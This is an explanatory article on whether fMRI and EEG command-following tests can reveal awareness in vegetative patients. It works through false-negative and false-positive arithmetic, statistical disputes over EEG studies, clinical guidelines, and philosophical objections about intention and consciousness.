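Repeating the scan on another day helps when sleep, movement or fluctuating alertness caused the negative result. Aphasia, deafness or damage to the target region would affect every scan, so three negative scans provide weaker evidence than three independent tests would. Changing the task may help more than repeating the same one, as the hand-squeezing results suggest.

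### What a negative scan is worth

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 unresponsive patients can in fact follow commands. Suppose also that the test detects 38 per cent of those who can, and that it never gives a false positive. It will be positive in 76 of the 200 and miss the other 124. The 800 who cannot follow commands will also have negative results, which makes 924 negative results in all. The chance that a patient with a negative result can follow commands is therefore:

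124 ÷ (124 + 800) = 13 per cent

The chance that the patient could follow commands was 20 per cent before the scan, and the negative result barely lowered it. A test that detected 90 per cent of those who can follow commands would have lowered it to about 2 per cent.

The 38 per cent comes from the six-centre study and pools fMRI with EEG. For patients who had only fMRI, the figure was 31 per cent, and a negative result would leave the chance of awareness at about 15 per cent. Both detection rates come from people who respond at the bedside, and may not apply to those who do not. Unresponsive patients tend to have worse injuries, which would make the test less sensitive. But some may be unresponsive only because they cannot move. Their memory and attention may be better than those of many minimally conscious patients, so the test might detect more of them.

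The starting figure of 20 per cent is uncertain too. It is roughly the share of vegetative patients who respond on a scan, and if the scans miss people, the share who can follow commands must be higher. Taken literally, the six-centre results imply that it is much higher. If the tests detect only 38 per cent of those who can follow commands and never give a false positive, then about 156 of the 241 patients, or 65 per cent, could follow commands, though only 60 responded. That would include 96 of the 181 patients with negative results, just over half, so a negative result would do little to rule out the ability.

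That estimate is probably too high, most likely because it assumes no false positives. If 20 per cent of the patients who could not follow commands passed anyway, the same results would imply that only about 27 per cent of the 241 could follow them. The estimate of how many patients the tests miss therefore depends on the false-positive rate, and the EEG evidence on that rate is mixed.

### The EEG version and its statistics

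In 2011 Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that bedside EEG showed three of 16 vegetative patients could imagine moving a hand or their toes on request. They had trained software to tell the two kinds of imagery apart, and counted a patient as positive if it did so more often than chance. They shared their data and code with Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues in New York, who disputed the result in 2013 in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*. The original statistics treated each trial as independent, but the patients' recordings contained slowly drifting muscle activity, which made neighbouring trials resemble each other whatever the patient was doing. With a test that allowed for this, the healthy volunteers still passed but only one of the three patients did, and that patient no longer passed after a correction for the number of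 people tested. The correction was severe for this patient, whose recording was too short to produce a p-value below 0.029 however clear the response. But Goldfine and colleagues also found none of the usual EEG changes of imagined movement in any of the 16, which is harder to explain by a lack of data. In their reply, Cruse and Owen's team pointed to a revised method, which Cruse, Chennu and colleagues had used in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2012) to report attempted hand movements in one patient who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years. The reanalysis removes most of the reason for thinking that the three patients followed the command, though it does not show that they were unaware.

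The New York group's own method has since been found to have a statistical flaw too. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from hospital patients who had been given no command, so every positive result was false. Seven of the ten flagged 7 per cent of patients or fewer, including the 2011 analysis by Cruse and Owen's team. The other three flagged between 14 and 23 per cent. The highest rate came from a test that Goldfine and colleagues had published in 2011, which compares the strength of brain rhythms during the task and at rest. It treated related measurements as independent, much the same mistake that they later found in Cruse's work. With the error corrected, the test flagged fewer than 1 per cent of a new set of patients and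 still detected imagery in 93 per cent of sessions with people who had had strokes.

These figures come from software that the team rebuilt from publications. When the team wrote second versions of two of the analyses from the same publications, the results disagreed with the first. The figures do not give the false-positive rate in patients who hear a command and fail to follow it. They do not concern fMRI either, but they are relevant to the six-centre study, where some centres compared brain rhythms in a similar way and patients could have several attempts. One of the ten analyses flagged 14 per cent of patients after one run and 63 per cent after seven. Repeated testing is an obvious way to miss fewer patients, but only if researchers tighten the threshold to allow for the number of attempts.

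### What guidelines advise

Clinical guidelines permit these tests but don't make them routine. In the United States, Giacino and colleagues found too little evidence to support or reject the routine use of functional imaging. They cited one study in which mental-imagery fMRI was positive in only three of 28 vegetative patients (11 per cent), and reasoned that scanning everyone would rarely change the diagnosis. The American Academy of Neurology's summary for clinicians, *Disorders of Consciousness (DoC) Practice Recommendations*, says that doctors "may" use imaging or EEG when repeated bedside examinations leave the diagnosis unclear, or when a problem such as severe muscle stiffness makes those examinations unreliable. If a scan suggests awareness not seen at the bedside, doctors may re-examine the patient often and delay any decision to reduce rehabilitation. The academy reaffirmed the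 guideline, *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018), in July 2024, according to its web page.

European advice is somewhat more favourable. *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma* (Kondziella, Bender and colleagues, 2020) suggests considering command-following tests with fMRI or EEG, whenever feasible, for any patient who does not follow commands at the bedside, though this too is a weak recommendation. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians proposed in 2020 that researchers study the techniques further before doctors use them routinely.

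Under the European guideline, doctors should also classify a patient by the highest level of consciousness that any method reveals, whether bedside examination, imaging or EEG. A negative scan therefore can never lower a diagnosis, which is sensible for a test that misses so many people. But false positives accumulate with each extra test, because further tests can only raise the diagnosis. To deal with this, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a positive EEG result also state how often the same procedure, with the same number of attempts, gives a positive result when nobody has given a command.

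## Does the brain activity show awareness?

Most critics of the 2006 paper worried that the woman may not have been aware even if her brain activity was real, and stricter statistics cannot settle that question. To conclude that she was aware, researchers have to show that the activity came from imagery, that she produced the imagery deliberately, and that she is unlikely to have done so unconsciously. Critics have disputed each of these claims, sometimes while accepting the others.

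### Whether words alone could cause the activity

*Science* published two objections in March 2007. In one of them, *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Greenberg (2007) pointed out that each instruction ended by naming the thing to imagine, so hearing "tennis" or "home" might have set off the activity without any decision by the patient. He proposed two control sentences. The first, "Sharleen was playing tennis", mentions the game but is not an instruction, so if it produced the same activity, the activity would not show that the patient had followed an instruction. The second, "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis", is an instruction about the home but ends with "tennis". Activity linked to imagining the house would suggest that the patient had understood the sentence, while activity linked to imagining tennis would suggest that she had reacted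 to the last word. The first sentence is the cleaner control, because someone who fully understood the second might imagine the game and then the house.

In a comment with the same title, Nachev and Husain (2007) argued more generally that even if imagining tennis always activates a brain area, activity in that area does not prove that someone is imagining tennis. It would prove this only if the activity could not occur without the imagery. They also noted that the instructions "imagine playing tennis" and "relax" differ in wording as well as in task, and that the team had not tried the obvious alternative, "do not imagine playing tennis".

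A patient whose brain responded differently to those two nearly identical sentences would very probably have understood them. The same response to both would reveal much less, because people told not to think of something often think of it anyway, and the supplementary motor area also becomes active when people hold back a movement, as Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker noted in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state* (2010).

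Owen's team replied to the two comments in the same issue of *Science*, and the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne discuss the reply in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010). The team pointed out that the activity had lasted 30 seconds, whereas priming usually fades in under a second, and that it was in areas associated with imagery, not with the meanings of words. They had also played non-instructive sentences to a healthy volunteer. "The man played tennis" did not increase activity in his supplementary motor area, and "The man walked around his house" did not increase it in his parahippocampal region.

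That last test is close to the one Greenberg asked for, but it involved only one person. If such sentences activated these areas in three healthy people out of ten, a single volunteer would show no activation there 70 per cent of the time. The man tested also had an intact brain. Shea and Bayne recommend playing the same sentences to vegetative patients, whose automatic responses might be different.

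The argument from location is weaker than it looks, because the supplementary motor area responds to many things besides imagined movement. According to Nachev and Hacker, these include watching other people act and seeing objects associated with an action, even when the objects appear too briefly to notice.

The duration of the activity is better evidence, but fMRI can exaggerate it because a short burst of nerve activity raises blood oxygen for about 15 seconds. That is half of an imagery period, so the last ten seconds of each period would be the most informative. Shea and Bayne could not tell whether the team had analysed different parts of the period separately. In the 2010 study, the activity lasted throughout each imagery period, so a brief reaction to a word is an unlikely explanation for those five patients' results.

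Some unconscious effects do last for minutes, however. *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness* (Levy and Savulescu, 2009) describes experiments in which psychologists exposed people to stimuli related to high performance and then gave them a word puzzle. When told to stop after two minutes, these people were more likely than others to carry on. In another version, the experimenters interrupted them after one minute, made them wait for five, and offered a more enjoyable task instead. They were still more likely to return to the puzzle, so the unconsciously prompted goal had apparently survived the wait. But as Levy and Savulescu acknowledge, these people were awake and knew they were doing a puzzle. The experiments therefore show only that duration does not prove consciousness, not that an unconscious person could keep up a task for half a minute.

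The 2010 communication task answers Greenberg better because it used the same cue for both replies. The researchers had mentioned both kinds of imagery to Patient 23 beforehand, so an automatic reaction to their words should have favoured neither kind, or the same kind every time. To produce his five correct answers automatically, his brain would have had to do far more than react to the last word. It would have had to retrieve a fact, convert it into imagery by a rule he had just learned, and keep the imagery going.

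But he was only one patient. Greenberg's objection still applies to the 2006 patient and the other four who responded in 2010, because they heard cues that named the task, though the length of their responses weakens it. Shea and Bayne suggest a test that more patients might manage, in which researchers tell the patient in advance to switch between imagining tennis and imagining the house when a certain tone sounds. The tone has no meaning of its own, and the patient doesn't have to recall a fact or choose a reply.

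### Language processing under anaesthetic

Greenberg's objection depends partly on how much language a brain can process without awareness. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 suggests that it can process more than many researchers had assumed. Sameer Sheth and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas studied seven patients under general anaesthetic, mainly propofol, during epilepsy surgery, as Nield (2026) reports in *A Small Part of Your Brain May Still Be Listening Under Anesthesia*. They recorded from hundreds of individual nerve cells through thin probes inserted into the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for memory.

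The researchers first played a repeated tone with an occasional different one. Some cells responded differently to the odd tone, and the difference grew over the session. They then played educational videos and storytelling podcasts. Activity in the hippocampus differed for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and carried information about the meaning of upcoming words. Sheth told Scientific American that the hippocampus does this "without awareness".

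Owen's team had never treated a response to speech as proof of awareness, and these results support that caution. They also make part of Greenberg's explanation more plausible, since an unconscious brain might register the meaning of the word "tennis". But his explanation also requires the word to set off activity that looks like half a minute of imagined movement, and the Baylor study did not test for that. Nobody asked the patients to imagine anything. Their nerve cells responded to speech while it was playing, whereas in the imagery test the activity continues after the voice stops. The probes also recorded electrical signals in the hippocampus, while the imagery test measures blood oxygen in the supplementary motor area.

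Only seven people took part, and Nield notes that other anaesthetics, sleep and coma might give different results. A brain that propofol has temporarily suppressed may also process language better than one with permanent damage. A more direct test would be to scan people under anaesthetic while playing them the instruction "imagine playing tennis". Sustained activity in the expected areas would be a serious problem for the imagery test, unless the people were still aware.

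### What a positive scan is worth

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Nachev and Hacker call its use in the 2006 paper a fallacy, because activity that accompanies a mental process can also occur without it. They are right as a point of logic, but doctors regularly infer a disease from a symptom that has other possible causes. The strength of the inference depends on how often the activity occurs in people who are not following the command.

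Take the same 1,000 unresponsive patients as before, of whom 200 can follow commands, and a test that detects 38 per cent of those who can. It gives 76 true positives. If 5 per cent of the other 800 also test positive, there are 40 false positives, and the chance that a patient with a positive scan can follow commands is:

76 ÷ (76 + 40) = 66 per cent

With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, there are only eight false positives, and the chance that a patient with a positive scan is aware rises to 90 per cent. With a rate of 14 per cent, the lowest among the three faulty EEG analyses that Gorenshtein's team identified, that chance falls to 40 per cent. A positive scan is therefore much more informative than a negative one, but how informative it is depends on the false-positive rate, which nobody knows well.

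Researchers can measure how often noise causes a false positive by analysing recordings from people who heard no command. They cannot easily measure how often real activity appears in a patient who hears the command but does not follow it. They would need a group of patients who were certainly not following it, and a bedside examination cannot identify them, because the scan is meant to find people whom the examination misses. Repeating the scan reduces errors from noise but not from automatic reactions, since a patient whose brain reacts automatically to "tennis" today may well do so tomorrow.

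Scanning anaesthetised volunteers could provide a partial check. If none of 60 showed the activity, the false-positive rate in people like them would probably be below 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 volunteers, again if none showed the activity. The rate might still be different in patients with brain injuries, the people the test is meant for.

Nachev and Hacker conclude that the inference from brain activity to awareness is invalid. We can explain wet grass by rain, they say, because we know what usually makes grass wet, but we have no such knowledge of brain activity in vegetative patients. They also cite people with parietal lobe damage who fail to notice an object on one side when another appears on the opposite side. These patients' visual areas still respond strongly to the missed object. If the patients were unresponsive, a researcher might wrongly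 conclude from this activity that they had seen it.

This is good evidence that familiar brain activity can occur without awareness after an injury. However, the comparison with imagery is imperfect because the unnoticed object is in front of the patient's eyes and can activate the visual areas directly, while nothing in the scanner looks or sounds like a tennis match. An explanation based on automatic activity also has to account for two patterns, each of which follows its own instruction and stops at "relax". This makes that explanation less likely, but the false-positive rate is still unknown.

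Shea and Bayne think that researchers can make progress without a definitive test for consciousness. Doctors diagnosed and treated hepatitis C before they could detect the virus, by combining liver tests with the patient's history. Consciousness might similarly be the common cause of results on several different tests. One candidate test uses a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. If the tone and the puff overlap, people can learn to blink at the tone without realising that it predicts the puff, but if there is a gap between them, people seem to learn only when they are aware of the connection. If patients who passed one such test tended to pass the others, each test would become more credible. The six-centre study is discouraging on this point, because its fMRI and EEG results agreed about as often as chance would predict.

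### Whether the response was deliberate

Even if the activity came from imagery, the patient may not have chosen to produce it. In their 2006 paper, Owen and his colleagues called her response a decision to cooperate, and Nachev and Husain objected that a decision requires evidence of choice. If her scan had shown nothing, Owen's team would have concluded that she was unaware, not that she had refused. No result could have counted as a refusal, so the experiment could not show that she was able to choose.

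Nachev and Hacker describe a hypothetical patient who might produce the same scans without choosing anything. This patient keeps following each instruction until the next one arrives, which they compare to a keyboard with sticky keys. Such a patient would imagine tennis when told to and stop when told to relax, as the 2006 patient seemed to do. But this would still require some understanding of language and the ability to generate two kinds of imagery, so the example is a stronger objection to the word "decision" than to the claim that the 2006 patient understood what she heard.

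The idea that the cue triggers the imagery automatically fits Patient 23 less well, because the same cue led him to imagine tennis after some questions and walking after others. Nachev and Hacker, writing before his results appeared, considered a patient who could answer six simple questions about the past. They would credit that patient with only the abilities needed to answer them, since a simple computer program could do the same. They contrast this patient with Jean-Dominique Bauby, who dictated a book by blinking and clearly had all his mental powers. Shea and Bayne think that reliably correct answers to a range of biographical questions would show consciousness beyond reasonable doubt. Their view is more persuasive, because a program can answer such questions if someone gives it the facts, but Patient 23 had to remember them and apply a new rule, which people ordinarily do consciously.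 Nachev and Hacker are right, though, that five answers reveal little about what else he could do.

Imagery can also occur without intention, as when a tune comes into someone's head while they are trying to concentrate on something else. Drayson argues in *Intentional action and the post-coma patient* that an fMRI scan may look the same whether a person imagines tennis on purpose or the images simply arise. Scans of healthy people having spontaneous images of tennis would help test this, but it is hard to see how researchers could obtain them, because asking volunteers to imagine tennis unintentionally already gives them an instruction to follow.

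If the images arose by themselves, they would have to appear after each instruction, last half a minute and disappear at "relax". That could easily happen once by coincidence, but a whole series suggests at least that the words controlled the imagery. Drayson would reply that the words could do this without the patient controlling the imagery herself. Yet if she did have images of her house, she may have experienced them, whether or not she called them up. The objection could therefore undermine the inference from deliberate action to consciousness without ruling out that she was conscious.

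Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, reaches a similar position with a different argument. He compares patients who respond in the scanner to people with severe akinetic mutism, in which brain damage leaves a person unable to form and maintain intentions to act. He thinks the patients who respond are probably conscious, but that their responses do not show that they act intentionally.

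People with akinetic mutism may do nothing on their own, but when prompted they may follow instructions, answer questions, or read something and answer questions about it. Neil Levy describes this in *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a blog post on joint work with Will Davies. The condition can also look like the vegetative state at the bedside. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism* describes a patient who had large injuries on the inner surface of both frontal lobes, and whose long unresponsiveness and disorganised EEG were compatible with a diagnosis of vegetative state. The 2006 patient also had extensive frontal damage.

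The comparison could explain why the patient did not try to attract anyone's attention. By itself, it does not explain why she responded to a request to imagine tennis but not to a request to move. Damage to the pathways that control movement might explain that difference, and Shea and Bayne note that many vegetative patients also have wasted muscles or stiffened joints.

Klein's view that such patients are conscious rests partly on what people with akinetic mutism say. Those with milder forms describe a curiously empty state of mind, and some who recover remember their surroundings. Levy and Davies doubt that this evidence applies to people who give no sign of consciousness. The mildly affected patients may have been prompted into their answers, and those who recover may remember information they took in without consciously experiencing it.

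### Whether following a command requires consciousness

Even a deliberate response might be unconscious. In a 2008 paper that Shea and Bayne discuss, Levy argued that people often act without being conscious of what guides them. His evidence included an experiment in which people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. Other researchers later failed to reproduce that result, but there are better examples, such as the small corrections people make without noticing when reaching for something.

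Levy and Savulescu add the case of Ken Parks, who in 1987 drove 23 kilometres through the Ontario suburbs and stabbed his wife's parents. The court accepted that he had acted in a state of automatism, in which people do complicated things, apparently without being conscious. He must have responded to the layout of the streets, though nobody knows whether he obeyed the traffic lights. Levy and Savulescu concede that there is little direct evidence that people in this state are unconscious. They still think the evidence on balance may favour consciousness in the 2006 patient.

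Shea and Bayne reply that unconscious actions are usually well practised, like driving a familiar route, and few people have much practice at imagining tennis on instruction. People acting automatically are also usually conscious of what they are responding to. A lorry driver on "autopilot", for example, still sees the road. The patient might therefore have been conscious of the instruction even if she was not conscious of carrying it out. Shea and Bayne consider this fairly strong evidence, but not proof.

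They also point out that doctors already accept the same reasoning at the bedside. Doctors count a patient who repeatedly moves a hand on request as minimally conscious, even if the patient never describes an experience or shows that they could have refused. A reader from Owen's university made a similar point under Levy's post, arguing that if responding to a command is not evidence of consciousness, the standard coma scales are flawed too. Levy accepted much of this, and thinks that some of the inconsistent, undemanding responses that doctors count as signs of minimal consciousness may be automatic. Nachev and Hacker are similarly strict. They would not say that someone who blinks on command understands the command unless that person responds differently to "do not blink".

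Few doctors would deny that a hand squeeze is evidence of consciousness, and anyone who accepts it should accept deliberate imagery as well. But researchers must first establish that the imagery happened. An examiner can see a hand close, whereas a researcher has to infer imagined tennis from changes in blood oxygen, and the false-positive rate of that inference is still uncertain.

Some scientists hold that researchers can establish consciousness only through people's reports of their own mental states. The neurologist Lionel Naccache took this position in a commentary on the 2006 paper, whose patient gave no such reports. Patient 23's answers were reports of a kind, but they described his past rather than what he was experiencing. Shea and Bayne reject the requirement because most people accept that babies and many animals are conscious even though they cannot report anything.

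### What kind of consciousness

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two senses of "consciousness". Information is access conscious if a person can use it for reasoning, planning and action. A state is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to be in it. Levy and Savulescu regard following an instruction as evidence of some access consciousness. Access and phenomenal consciousness normally occur together in healthy people, so it is reasonable to suspect that a patient who can use information also has experiences, but a brain injury might leave one without the other.

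The distinction affects what doctors and families should conclude. If a patient has unpleasant experiences, however simple, doctors have reason to give pain relief. Levy and Savulescu argue that a serious interest in continuing to live requires more, including a sense of oneself as existing over time, and that the imagery results do not show that patients have this sense.

The scans also don't show what the experience would be like. Shea and Bayne expect any consciousness in these patients to be fragmentary, perhaps like delirium or dreaming, and warn against picturing someone with a clear mind trapped in a motionless body. The neurologist Allan Ropper likewise wrote in *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, the editorial that accompanied the 2010 study, that brain activity is not evidence of a stream of thought, memory, self-awareness, or despair at one's situation. He quoted Nachev and Husain's objection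 with approval, but found the evidence that one patient had communicated more persuasive. Ropper's list only partly applies to that patient, who could not have answered questions about his own life without some memory of it.
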